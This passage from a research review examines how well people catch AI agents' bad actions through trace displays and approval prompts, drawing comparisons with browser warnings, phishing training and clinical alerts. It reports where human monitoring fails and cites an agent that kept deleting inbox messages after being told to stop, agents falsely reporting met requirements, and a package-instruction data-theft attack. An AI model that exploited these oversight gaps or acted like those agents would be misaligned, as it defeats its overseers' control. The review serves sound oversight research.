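Participants resolved 75% of the billing defects but only 8% of those in a timetable program that merged back-to-back classes, although average confidence for each of the six tasks stayed between 3.83 and 4.50. The 39% catch rate is therefore specific to this set of defects. Beginners in Python resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent 62% of the time without typing on tasks where they resolved the defect and 43% on tasks where they missed it, perhaps because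 they were reading or thinking. Treating clicks and keystrokes as a measure of engagement could therefore have misled a tester.

### Fewer bad actions or more catches

An oversight method can also reduce harm without making reviewers better at detecting problems. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents in a live web environment under four strategies, which differed in how the person and agent divided the work and how closely the person was involved. The choice of strategy affected how many problematic actions participants were exposed to more reliably than it affected their ability to correct them. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but participants' success at stopping the visible ones did not improve as much.

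A report that an interface "reduced harm" does not show that reviewers caught a larger share of bad actions. Suppose, with invented figures, that agreeing on a plan first cuts an agent's bad actions from 20 to 10 per thousand, and that reviewers catch 40% with or without the plan. The number that get through falls from 12 to 6 per thousand, which may be reason enough for a company to adopt the method. But reviewers still miss 60% of bad actions, and the benefit disappears if a later version of the agent makes mistakes that planning does not prevent. To measure detection, testers have to show reviewers the same bad actions under both methods.

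None of the four strategies was rated best overall, and trust was the rating that differed most clearly between contexts. Chen and colleagues conclude from participants' comments that having controls was not enough, because people also had to recognise, while the agent was working, when their judgement was needed. Control set up in advance can fail for a similar reason. In Yan's (2026) approval-prompt experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people who wrote permission rules blocked fewer unwanted actions than people who were asked to approve each action.

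### Displays that improved performance

Other studies have found better performance with some form of display or supervision, although most of them measured something other than the catch rate.

In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested a display that separates an agent's reasoning, tool use and results, and adds a timeline of how long each part took. Eight people answered questions about the records of two research tasks, one with this display and the other with the agent's standard dashboard. With the new display, they took 90 seconds per question instead of 145, answered 93% correctly instead of 80%, and reported less effort and frustration. The accuracy gain is less certain than the speed gain because a single score of 50% pulled down the dashboard's average. Both interfaces contained the same categories of information, so the arrangement alone appears to have helped.

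A reviewer who can quickly find out what an agent did has more time to judge whether it should have done it. But the test questions were about particular facts, such as which files the agent had produced, and the researchers told participants where to find the relevant information. In ordinary review, nobody tells the reviewer which fact to look up. The test therefore covers interpretation and some of the searching, but not whether reviewers notice that something needs attention.

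Some displays also try to help people notice problems. VibeTrace, the display for coding agents described in *From Watching to Steering* (2026), draws each stage of a job as a graph of actions and colours failed actions red. This should help people find failures that the software can detect, but the refund error in the gym program would have looked like any other completed step.

Researchers sometimes infer better oversight from ratings alone. In *Graph of Trace* (2026), experts viewed seven cases of a scientific agent's work as a live graph. They gave the graph an average of 4.43 for interpretability, and gave 2.51 for usability when they had only the dialogues, logs and source code. The paper concludes that the graph enabled "real-time auditing", but these ratings don't show whether the experts would have found more errors with it. The researchers also checked the graph against the agent's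 actual run, which many evaluations of summaries don't do. Across the seven cases, the graph represented 101 of 103 steps and 120 of 125 links correctly.

Research on "dark patterns", website designs that steer people into choices against their interests, comes closest to showing a higher catch rate. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 22 people do eight online tasks themselves and supervise OpenAI's Operator agent on eight others. Every task contained a dark pattern. For the supervised tasks, participants watched recordings that showed the agent's written plan beside its actions, and they could pause, let the agent continue or skip the task.

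People avoided the manipulation more often when supervising than when working alone for 10 of the 16 designs, equally often for four and less often for two. Avoidance of harmful default settings rose from 33% to 80% and of trick questions from 45% to 82%, but avoidance of forced registration fell from 40% to 25%. Each percentage comes from only about 11 people. Participants were also less aware of the manipulation when supervising, reporting that they noticed none in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when working alone.

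These results count in favour of supervision, and they also show that people can avoid a harm they have not identified. Participants often stopped a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. This precaution is sensible, but the experiment included no harmless tasks, so Tang and colleagues could not measure how often it would have stopped good work. Operator had also been the best of the agents at avoiding these designs, so some of the improvement may have come from the agent. The experiment compared doing a task with supervising it, so it does not establish which kind of display works best.

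Another positive result involves no human reviewer. Zhao and colleagues had a second AI model audit agents that had to produce 15 files. The auditor broke the task into criteria and checked each one against the transcript and the files. Across 50 runs, one small model's completion rate rose from 44% to 78% after one audit and a chance to make corrections. Some of that model's files had never been saved because it had tried to write them to a forbidden location. An agent's own summary might list such files as finished, so a review pane could include a similar check. The completion rate measured only whether the files existed, not whether their contents were right.

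The specification summary's 65% is still the most encouraging result from changing the display for human reviewers. The summary lost its advantage when the same research group built the idea into a review pane and balanced the tasks. The two tests also differed in their participants, agent model and time limit, so the second does not refute the first.

### How traces reassure without helping

The studies suggest several reasons why a trace can reassure people who have missed an error. Most of the evidence comes from participants' own accounts of their decisions. None of the experiments removed just one element, such as the check marks, to see whether confidence fell, so the explanations are plausible but not yet established.

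In the study of three summaries, participants who accepted a wrong answer most often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One misled participant wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable". A sensible plan is weak evidence that the answer is correct, because many errors occur when the agent carries the plan out. The right method for the aquarium question is to find the prices, multiply the daily ticket price by the number of visits and subtract the cost of the passes, but an agent can follow these steps with a made-up price. The flowchart, which gave the process the most prominence, had the lowest error-finding rate. But reviewers also used the process to find missing steps and felt lost without it, so removing it is no solution. In the later study, participants cited reasonable plans both when they were right and when they were wrong, so finding a process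 reasonable was little evidence that the answer was correct.

The mere presence of evidence can reassure people. Participants who accepted wrong answers pointed out that the summary had a source for every criterion they could think of. Some had not opened all the screenshots behind a claim. Others checked the parts where an error would be obvious, such as the arithmetic, and missed a mistake elsewhere. A source link is useful to reviewers who open it and check whether it supports the claim, but those who only notice that it exists may accept the claim without checking.

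The agent also chooses which evidence reviewers see first. One participant complained that citations let users check an answer only along the agent's own path, when other sources on the web might disagree. Tang and colleagues observed the same narrowing when people watched an agent shop. Several participants looked only at the product the agent had selected, and one said "I did not even see other ones". Following a live display may also use up the attention reviewers need for the page, so they could work hard at supervising and still miss the problem. Eight participants described switching between the agent's plan and its actions, often missing an action as the screen changed. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice.

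Check marks add a verdict to the evidence. In both studies of the specification, the marks were based on the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the reviewer saw a green check mark. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that these false marks may have contributed to reviewers' higher confidence when they missed errors. One participant remarked on the lack of doubt: "It just seems like it's 100% confident". A yellow question mark for missing information is better than a list that can only be ticked, but it appears only if the agent recognises that the information is missing.

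Passing tests give false confidence when people assume they cover requirements that were never tested. One programmer told Dissanayake and colleagues, of the supplied tests and the automatic checks, "When both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Another, whose checks had also passed, noticed that the supplied example did not include mixed upper- and lower-case entries, tested that requirement and found the defect. The researchers propose that interfaces show what a passing check establishes and list the requirements that remain untested. They have not tested this proposal, and people could also accept such a list after only a glance.

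## Approval prompts and the record of security warnings

With an approval prompt, a reviewer judges an action before it runs, and so should have the best chance of preventing harm. But prompts may appear dozens of times a day, in the middle of other work, and show no more than a line of code. Anthropic measured what people catch under these conditions before it made auto mode the usual setting in Claude Code. In auto mode, a second model reviews an agent's actions.

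### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom a research vendor paid to take part in a coding study in an environment built for it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. This planted bad action never ran, whatever the tester answered.

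Only 143 testers refused it, a catch rate of 13.6%. The automated check behind auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic adds that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused 6 that the check allowed. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
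| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the check and the tester to allow each command would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than the check stopped alone. A human reviewer adds most by catching what the software misses, and these testers rarely did. They refused 14.6% of the commands the check blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, so the commands the software missed were probably harder for people to catch as well.

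Testers also got worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automated check's rate stayed flat. Declining attention is the obvious explanation, but some of the drop may reflect a change in who was answering. People who approve everything quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so they could account for more of the later answers unless the dangerous command appeared at a random point.

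Anthropic was testing its own product and published the results to justify a change to it. The testers had nothing of their own at risk. A developer might look harder at a command that threatened months of their own work, and would know the project better, so the 13.6% may be lower than the catch rate of real users. Anthropic reports no confidence ratings, so readers can't tell how many of the 910 approvals were high-confidence misses and how many were clicks made without any judgement.

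Anthropic also does not give false-alarm rates for this experiment, but false alarms are unlikely to explain such a large gap. If the testers wrongly refused 3% of safe commands, their sensitivity, d′, would be z(0.136) − z(0.03), or about 0.8. The automated check would have a d′ that low only if it blocked about two-thirds of all safe commands, which few developers would tolerate. The check was almost certainly better than the testers on these commands, though how much better is uncertain.

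Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This agrees with the experiment but is weaker evidence, because users of the two modes may have differed in their habits and in the work they gave the agent, and because another model graded the harm.

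In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's, Willison (2026) accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make them safe, but notes that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, which would make safety depend less on either human or automated review.

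### Prompts in everyday use

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign of habit, but the approval rate is weak evidence of how many harmful requests users catch. If at least 97% of the requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve at least as many.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests, so they are evidently willing to say no. A plan is easier to judge because it comes before the work, is written in ordinary language, and covers the whole task. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ranks plans and previews of file changes as the most informative things a user can be asked to approve, and reports that most real prompts from commercial agents show only a raw command on a single line.

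But the 39% is not a catch rate either. A user may reject a plan because they would have done the job another way, and rejecting it only leads to a revised plan. Someone could reject many plans for such reasons and still approve the one that deletes the wrong folder. To compare the two kinds of prompt, a tester would have to plant the same bad action in both, showing it to some reviewers as a step in a plan and to others as a single command.

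Many users avoid the prompts altogether. By June 2026, 49.5% of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules are very broad, such as allowing any Python program to run. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examines how agents handle files, traces 105 of 290 reports partly to user review. In 80 of them the agent's actions ran with automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt told the user too little. Laboratory tests that force everyone to answer each prompt miss the problem of automatic approval. If a prompt catches half of all bad actions when it is on, but irritates half its users into switching it off, it catches only a quarter of bad actions overall.

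Developers describe themselves as more careful than Anthropic's testers were. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests".

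Most respondents (76.6%) said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This is a sensible use of limited attention, and it should work when a dangerous request looks dangerous, but it offers less protection against a harmful action inside a command that looks routine.

People can do much better with prompts in a more favourable setting. In Yan's experiment, 34 people without a software background approved or refused each of 18 actions in an agent's simulated day. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task and 5.9% of the required ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.8. Their prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. Seven of the 18 actions went beyond the task, so participants had reason to stay alert, and they spent less than two and a half minutes on their decisions in total.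 Developers who have to approve dozens of shell commands in an afternoon have none of these advantages.

Approval rates varied widely with the action. When the agent proposed to announce publicly that the user was travelling, 21% approved, but 88% approved when it proposed to phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do. An action that looks helpful is easy to approve even if it is outside the task.

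Yan also found that people who wrote their own permission rules blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than people who judged every action, yet the two groups' ratings of control, effort, understanding and predictability did not differ reliably. The rules themselves caused few of these failures. Most participants had set them to "ask", and participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that ran. Yan added participants to the rule-writing group after the initial random assignment, so the groups may have differed somewhat from the start.

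### Reassuring signs in browsers

Security researchers faced the same questions about web browsers long before there were AI agents to supervise. To alert users to danger, a browser can either display a sign of safety and rely on users to notice when it is missing, or interrupt them with a warning. The check marks and "Verified" labels in an agent's trace are signs of the first kind.

The usual sign was a padlock beside the address, shown when the connection used HTTPS, the protocol that encrypts traffic between a browser and a website. Some banks added a picture that each customer had chosen, and told customers not to enter a password unless they saw it. In *The Emperor’s New Security Indicators*, Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) asked 67 customers of one such bank to log in several times and made the clues of an attack more obvious each time.

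At one login, the researchers removed the padlock and the other signs of HTTPS. All 63 people whose behaviour they could confirm entered the password anyway. At the next, the customer's picture was replaced by a notice that misspelled "maintenance" and said the bank was upgrading the feature. Of 60 people, 58 carried on, including 23 of the 25 who were using their own accounts. Finally, a full-page warning advised people to close the site, and 27 of 57 did not log in. Everyone saw the clues in the same order, so growing suspicion may partly explain the later results, but it cannot explain why nobody reacted to the first clue.

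One participant disregarded the full-page warning because he then saw the correct picture, which was also meant to protect him but was a much weaker signal. Reviewers of an agent's work could make the same mistake by dismissing the only warning on the screen because they also see a row of green check marks.

Schechter and colleagues also tested whether people behave realistically in experiments. Some participants used their own bank accounts, and others played a doctor with an invented account. After the warning page, 8 of 22 people using their own accounts entered the password, compared with 22 of 35 role players. Telling some of the role players that their character cared about security made no significant difference. The gap between the role players and the people using their own accounts is the best reason to suspect that Anthropic's testers were less careful than real users, though it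 does not show how much less careful.

Some websites hold a certificate that ties them to a registered company, and browsers used to reassure people by showing the company's name beside the address. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) reports a Google experiment on real browsing that hid the name from 1% of the people using the standard version of Chrome and compared them with another 1% who still saw it, with millions of browsers in each group. If people relied on the name, some of those who no longer saw it should have hesitated.

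People submitted forms on 43.5% of visits to these pages whether or not the name was shown, and those offered their stored card details accepted them about equally often in both cases. The main difference was that people clicked the indicator more often when it was larger, perhaps by accident. The websites were genuine, so the experiment did not measure how many people fell victim to fraud. It did reproduce the situation the indicator was meant for, in which a site looks right except that the company's name is missing.

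Thompson and colleagues then showed 1,242 people a login page for PayPal or HSBC, sometimes with the wrong country beside the company's name. The error had no significant effect on how comfortable people felt about logging in. Few noticed it, and one who did wrote, "I never noticed the MX on a PayPal page, but it seems legit".

People show a similar gap between confidence and detection when they read web addresses. *Measuring Identity Confusion with Uniform Resource Locators* (Reynolds, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) reports that people were confident they could work out who ran a site from its address, but tricks that disguise the address still misled them.

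People also thought the padlock meant more than it did. It showed that nobody could listen in on the connection, but the site might still belong to a criminal. Von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark surveyed 1,880 Chrome users for *It builds trust with the customers*, and 89% misunderstood the padlock. When it was displayed, 74% said they would probably go on with an order from an unfamiliar shop, compared with 50% when it wasn't.

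The survey makes the padlock look protective, since half the respondents would apparently not have continued without it. But nobody stopped in Schechter's experiment, where people had a task other than evaluating the page. Von Zezschwitz and colleagues note that asking about trustworthiness draws attention to the padlock. They also cite an experiment by Ma and colleagues in which more people followed fraudulent links or entered passwords on fake sites when the signs of HTTPS were present.

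Google announced in *An Update on the Lock Icon* (Chromium Blog, May 2023) that it would retire Chrome's padlock icon. According to HKCERT's *Google will remove secure website indicators in Chrome 117*, Google did this because HTTPS had become "the norm, not the exception". Chrome replaced the padlock with a neutral settings icon and continued to warn people about unencrypted connections. The same reasoning applies to an agent's timeline. If nearly every step has a check mark, the marks carry little information, and a reviewer is unlikely to notice the step without one.

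### Warnings that interrupt

A warning that fills the screen is much harder to miss, but people can still click through it. Researchers have most often studied SSL warnings, which appear when a browser cannot confirm that it has reached the genuine site. SSL is an older name for the encryption involved.

*Crying Wolf* (Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues, 2009) reports a study in which 100 people saw such warnings while looking up information online. On a bank's website, 90% of Firefox 2 and Internet Explorer 7 users continued past the warning, compared with 55% of Firefox 3 users. On a university library's website, where less was at stake, 95% of Firefox 2 users, 100% of Internet Explorer 7 users and 60% of Firefox 3 users continued. The design of the warning mattered much more than the site.

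These results helped spread the belief that users ignore all warnings. In 2013, Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* tested that belief using more than 25 million warnings shown in Firefox and Chrome. Users continued past 9% to 23% of malware and phishing warnings, 33% of SSL warnings in Firefox, and 70.2% of SSL warnings in Chrome.

Real users were often more careful than people in laboratories. In a repeat of Sunshine's experiment, over 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them to continue past the warning, because they felt safe or wanted to finish the task. Any staged test of agent prompts may underestimate catch rates for the same reason. It may also overestimate them if participants guess that someone has planted a problem.

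Clicking through a warning is sometimes the right choice. Almost all malware warnings are correct, but many SSL warnings appear because a harmless website's certificate is misconfigured. People heeded the malware warnings more often, as one would hope. The click-through rate for SSL warnings includes both missed threats and correct decisions to proceed, and the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts has the same problem.

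The difference between the two browsers probably had several causes. Firefox saved a user's decision about a site, whereas Chrome showed the warning again at each visit. Akhawe and Felt found signs that people paid less attention to warnings they saw more often. The warning's design also mattered. When Google briefly ran a version of Firefox's warning in Chrome, the share of SSL warnings that people obeyed rose to 44%.

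In *Improving SSL Warnings* (2015), Felt, Ainslie and colleagues tried to write a warning that people would understand or, failing that, obey. They removed the technical terms and cut the text to a sentence that a sixth-grader could read. They made the safe choice a bright blue button and put the option to continue behind a link marked "Advanced". They then asked people where the threat came from, what data was at risk and how likely the warning was to be a false alarm, and collected 7,537 responses.

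People understood the new warning text poorly, as they did the existing warnings of four browsers. Yet in a field experiment, the share who heeded the warning rose by nearly 30 percentage points, and after Google adopted the design, that share rose from 37% to 62%. Felt and colleagues attribute the increase to the design's visual emphasis on the safe choice.

In signal detection terms, the redesign probably shifted people's criterion. They became readier to turn back, but they had learned little that would help them tell an attack from a badly configured site, so they presumably turned back from more of both. That tradeoff is good in a browser, where a false alarm usually means that someone misses one page. A similar design for an agent's prompts, with a large "Refuse" button and "Allow" behind a link, would probably raise the catch rate too. But it would also stop more of the work the user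 had asked for, and reviewers would be no better at telling bad commands from acceptable ones.

### Habituation

Habituation, the weakening of attention to a repeated signal, sets in before any conscious decision to ignore it. For *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Anthony Vance, Bonnie Anderson and colleagues recorded people's brain activity and eye movements over five days as security warnings appeared on a screen. Attention to the warnings declined over the week but partly recovered from one day to the next. The decline was much smaller when the warnings changed in appearance.

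The researchers then tested whether this affected behaviour. For three weeks, participants installed apps on their own phones and saw warnings about the permissions each app requested. People who saw a standard warning heeded it less and less. Those who saw one that varied in appearance also became less careful, but more slowly, and most still heeded it at the end.

Varying the appearance of prompts should therefore help when people have stopped noticing them. But it can only draw the reviewer's attention to the command, which helps little if the reviewer can't understand it. People might also eventually get used to the variation, and no one has shown how long the benefit would last at the rate coding agents ask for approval, which Anthropic puts at dozens or hundreds of decisions a day.

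Habituation is also only one possible reason for the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment. The testers may have been tired, or they may have reasonably expected the next prompt to be harmless after seeing 50 harmless ones. Changing how the prompts look should counteract habituation, and a break should help with tiredness. Neither would change a correct belief that nearly all prompts are safe, but occasional planted commands, followed by feedback, might. Hospital staff override alerts for a similar mix of reasons.

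To separate these explanations, testers could show one group a varying prompt and another a fixed one, with the same commands in the same order, and bring both groups back the next day. If the catch rate recovers overnight, a settled belief that bad commands are rare is unlikely to be the main cause. Whatever the cause, if testers plant the bad actions in the first ten minutes, they will overstate what reviewers catch later in the day.

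Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who rely on agents for a long time lose some of the skill they need to check the agents' work. Their suggestions include rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and adding deliberate points of friction. Their position paper draws more on research about other kinds of automation than on trials of these remedies with agents.

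### Training judged by simulated attacks

If an interface can't keep people attentive, an organisation might try to train them. Companies have for years trained staff to recognise phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to steal passwords or other information. They test the results with planted items, sending staff harmless imitations of such messages and recording who clicks.

Grant Ho and colleagues used this method in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025). They sent ten simulated attacks over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of a large healthcare organisation. Employees who had recently completed the annual security course were no less likely to fail than those who had taken it long before. The researchers also randomly assigned some employees to receive training as soon as they clicked on a simulated attack, which lowered the failure rate by only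 about 1.7 percentage points.

Staff were taking the courses, so completion certificates would have made the programme look effective. The simulated attacks showed that the courses had little effect on how staff responded. Most people spent very little time on the training material shown after they failed a simulated attack, so the trial is better evidence about training as organisations usually deliver it than about what a willing student could learn.

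The programmers Dissanayake and colleagues observed improved far more between rounds. They had learned how their own earlier programs had failed, they were doing similar tasks the same day, and they knew someone was watching. To find out which result is the better guide, a trial of training for agent reviewers would need to plant more bad actions in their ordinary work weeks after the training.

The message mattered more than the training. Fewer than 2% of recipients fell for a request to update an email password, but about 31% fell for a supposed change to the vacation policy. A company that sent the first message before a course and the second after it would wrongly conclude that the course had made employees much easier to fool. Testers therefore need to know how hard their planted items are to detect before they compare results.

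### Where the comparison with agent prompts holds

Browser warnings and approval prompts share the conditions that make people miss things. Both interrupt people who are trying to do something else. Real danger is rare in both, and most people who click through suffer no harm, so they learn to continue. Both also ask users to judge events they can't observe directly. The browser research is therefore good reason to expect that, with approval prompts, people will overlook missing security indicators, tire of repeated ones and behave differently when their own property is at risk.

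The comparison is weaker when it comes to what a prompt tells the user about danger. A browser shows a warning because it has found something suspicious, whereas an agent in a manual mode prompts for nearly every action of a certain type, so the prompt is barely evidence of danger. In Akhawe and Felt's records, people heeded the warnings that were usually right, but ordinary approval prompts have no comparable reputation for accuracy.

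An approval prompt may also fail to show what would happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a request to run a short setup script, which looks routine but allows any code in the script to run. Willison describes a similar attack, in which an outside software package comes with instructions to fetch some files before running its tests, and the program that fetches them steals data. A reviewer could read every word of such a prompt and still approve it. More attention would help only if it led the reviewer to open the script.

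A reviewer who understands a command still has to decide whether it fits the task. Deleting a folder is right in one job and disastrous in another, whereas a web page that steals passwords is bad for everyone. Browser makers can therefore compile a list of dangerous sites, but nobody can list every command that would be wrong for a particular user in a particular situation. This dependence on context makes the reviewer's job harder than a browser user's. It is also the best argument for keeping a person involved, because the user may have information that an automated check lacks.

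Refusing an agent's command is also more disruptive than leaving a suspicious website, since people can usually find what they need elsewhere online. A user who refuses a command may halt a job they have been waiting for, and has to work out what the agent should do instead. The large gains from Felt's redesign may therefore not carry over to agents, because they depended on making an easy choice more attractive.

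A browser also enforces its own warning by keeping the page closed until the user clicks. An agent that has only been told to ask may act without asking. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". It started deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop. An approval prompt protects the user only if separate software blocks the action until the user answers.

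Agent developers are now copying how browser makers dealt with too many warnings, by having software screen everything and involving people only in exceptional cases. Auto mode lets most actions run, blocks those it classifies as risky, and returns to manual prompts after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. People would see fewer prompts, and a larger share of those prompts would deserve attention.

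It is less clear whether they would catch more of the bad actions. In one of Yan's groups, a model approved eight harmless actions by itself and passed the other ten, including all seven bad ones, to the user. These participants blocked 53.9% of the bad actions, no better than the 59.6% among people who answered all 18 prompts. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the experiment could have missed a benefit that appears after a hundred. But even though seven of the ten actions they reviewed were bad, participants in the screened group still approved nearly half of the bad ones.

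## Clinical alerts and computer aids for clinicians

For more than 20 years, hospitals have recorded how doctors respond to computer warnings. Medication alert software checks a decision that a doctor has just made, whereas a diagnostic aid proposes a conclusion that the doctor has to judge, much as a reviewer judges an agent's work.

### Medication alerts and overrides

A hospital doctor usually prescribes a drug by entering an order on a computer. The software checks the order against the patient's record, including allergies, other medicines and test results, and against a database of known dangers. If it finds a danger, such as two drugs that cause bleeding when taken together, it interrupts the doctor with an alert. The doctor can cancel the order, change it, or override the alert, often after choosing a reason from a list.

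Doctors override most alerts. In their systematic review *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly and colleagues (2020) found average override rates of 46% to 96% across 23 studies. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023) reports that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 drug interaction alerts.

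Many of these overrides are justified. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) covers allergy warnings about drugs that the patient has tolerated. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes a reminder to check a patient's home medicines that appeared if the doctor opened the medicine list before the pharmacist had finished with it. A suicide-risk alert for nurses relied on diagnoses in the patient's general problem list, when it should have used the reason for admission, and gave them no way to respond. Dismissing such alerts is sensible, but it can become a habit that carries over to correct ones.

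Poly and colleagues found that the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. Doctors can miss many dangers even when that share is high. Suppose they override 900 of 1,000 alerts and experts later judge 90% of the overrides justified. The other 90 overridden alerts pointed to real dangers. If the 100 alerts doctors heeded all pointed to real dangers too, the doctors caught 100 of 190, or 53%. If only half did, they caught 50 of 140, or 36%. An audit of overrides alone would not distinguish between these cases, and neither percentage includes dangers that triggered no alert.

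Low override rates are just as hard to interpret. In *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* (2023), which covers 46,212 alerts, physicians overrode only 22% to 29%, depending on the type of visit. The alerts may have been unusually good, or the physicians may have accepted some that were wrong.

Details about the patient can help explain an override rate. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) examines warnings about anti-inflammatory painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of some of these drugs. Doctors overrode 37% of the 2,361 alerts. The rate was 60% for patients who had taken such a drug before, and the paper's totals imply only 4% for everyone else. Doctors may have reasoned that a patient who had already tolerated the drug could take it again.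 Researchers would have to follow up the patients to find out whether the doctors were right.

### Simulated patients and dangerous orders

Alert records also leave out the dangers that the software missed. A yearly test by the Leapfrog Group, a US organisation that rates hospitals, can reveal some of them. *Association of Hospital Public Quality Reporting With Electronic Health Record Medication Safety* (2021) explains that the test puts simulated patients and medication orders into the hospital's own system, as if a clinician were prescribing for real patients. The designers based the orders on real incidents in which patients were seriously harmed or died. The score depends on which dangerous orders produce a suitable warning.

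In *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (2020), Classen and colleagues found that hospitals' average score on the test rose from 53.9% in 2009 to 65.6% in 2018, so the average hospital still failed about a third of it. Scores rose from 69.8% to 85.6% for basic checks, such as known allergies, and from 29.6% to 46.1% for advanced checks, which depend on information such as laboratory results or diagnoses.

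Testing whether software flags dangerous orders does not measure how clinicians respond to the alerts. If software flags 66% of dangerous orders and doctors heed half of those alerts, the alerts stop only 33% of the dangerous orders. Switching on more alerts could raise the share of dangerous orders flagged but lower the share of alerts heeded, because doctors might start to override more of them. The same applies to an agent's review pane. A team can plant bad actions to test whether the pane's automatic checks mark them, but it needs a separate test with reviewers to learn whether anyone acts on the marks.

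Hospitals can also configure the same product in different ways. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) uses the Leapfrog test to compare a drug database as its makers designed it with the versions that hospitals run. People who use AI agents change their settings too, so a test of an oversight tool should use the settings those people work with.

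Users' opinions of these systems do seem somewhat informative. *Inpatient EHR User Experience and Hospital EHR Safety Performance* (2023) found that hospitals whose physicians rated their record systems more highly tended to score higher on the test. This is a correlation across hospitals, and well-run hospitals may do better on both.

### Computer aids in breast screening

Breast screening has one of the longest records of using diagnostic aids. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. US regulators approved CAD in 1998, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms among patients with Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans. Medical papers call the catch rate "sensitivity", but Wolfe (2016) notes in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* that psychologists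 use this term for d′.

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared about 496,000 mammograms read with computer-aided detection (CAD) and 130,000 read without it. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without it. The false-alarm rate was 8.4% with CAD and 8.6% without it, and the cancer detection rate was 4.1 per 1,000 examinations either way. Radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and others without it caught a smaller share of cancers when they used it. The comparison was not randomised, but it gave no sign of the benefit that had justified CAD's wide adoption.

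CAD's technical weaknesses are part of the explanation, and how people used it may be another part. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment in which incorrect CAD prompts led readers to miss cancers they had identified without help. A radiologist who expects the software to mark every cancer may look less carefully at an unmarked image.

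Newer software has done better. *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms* (Radiological Society of North America, 2025) describes an experiment in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. The radiologists were more accurate overall with AI, but there was no evidence of a change in their catch rate, false-alarm rate or reading time. Both findings can be true if their suspicion scores ranked the cases better without moving enough cases across the threshold for action.

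The strongest evidence in favour of AI comes from MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial of 105,934 women. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk and sent most to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. It also marked suspicious areas. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. False alarms were about equally common (1.5% with AI and 1.4% without), and radiologists did 44% fewer readings with AI.

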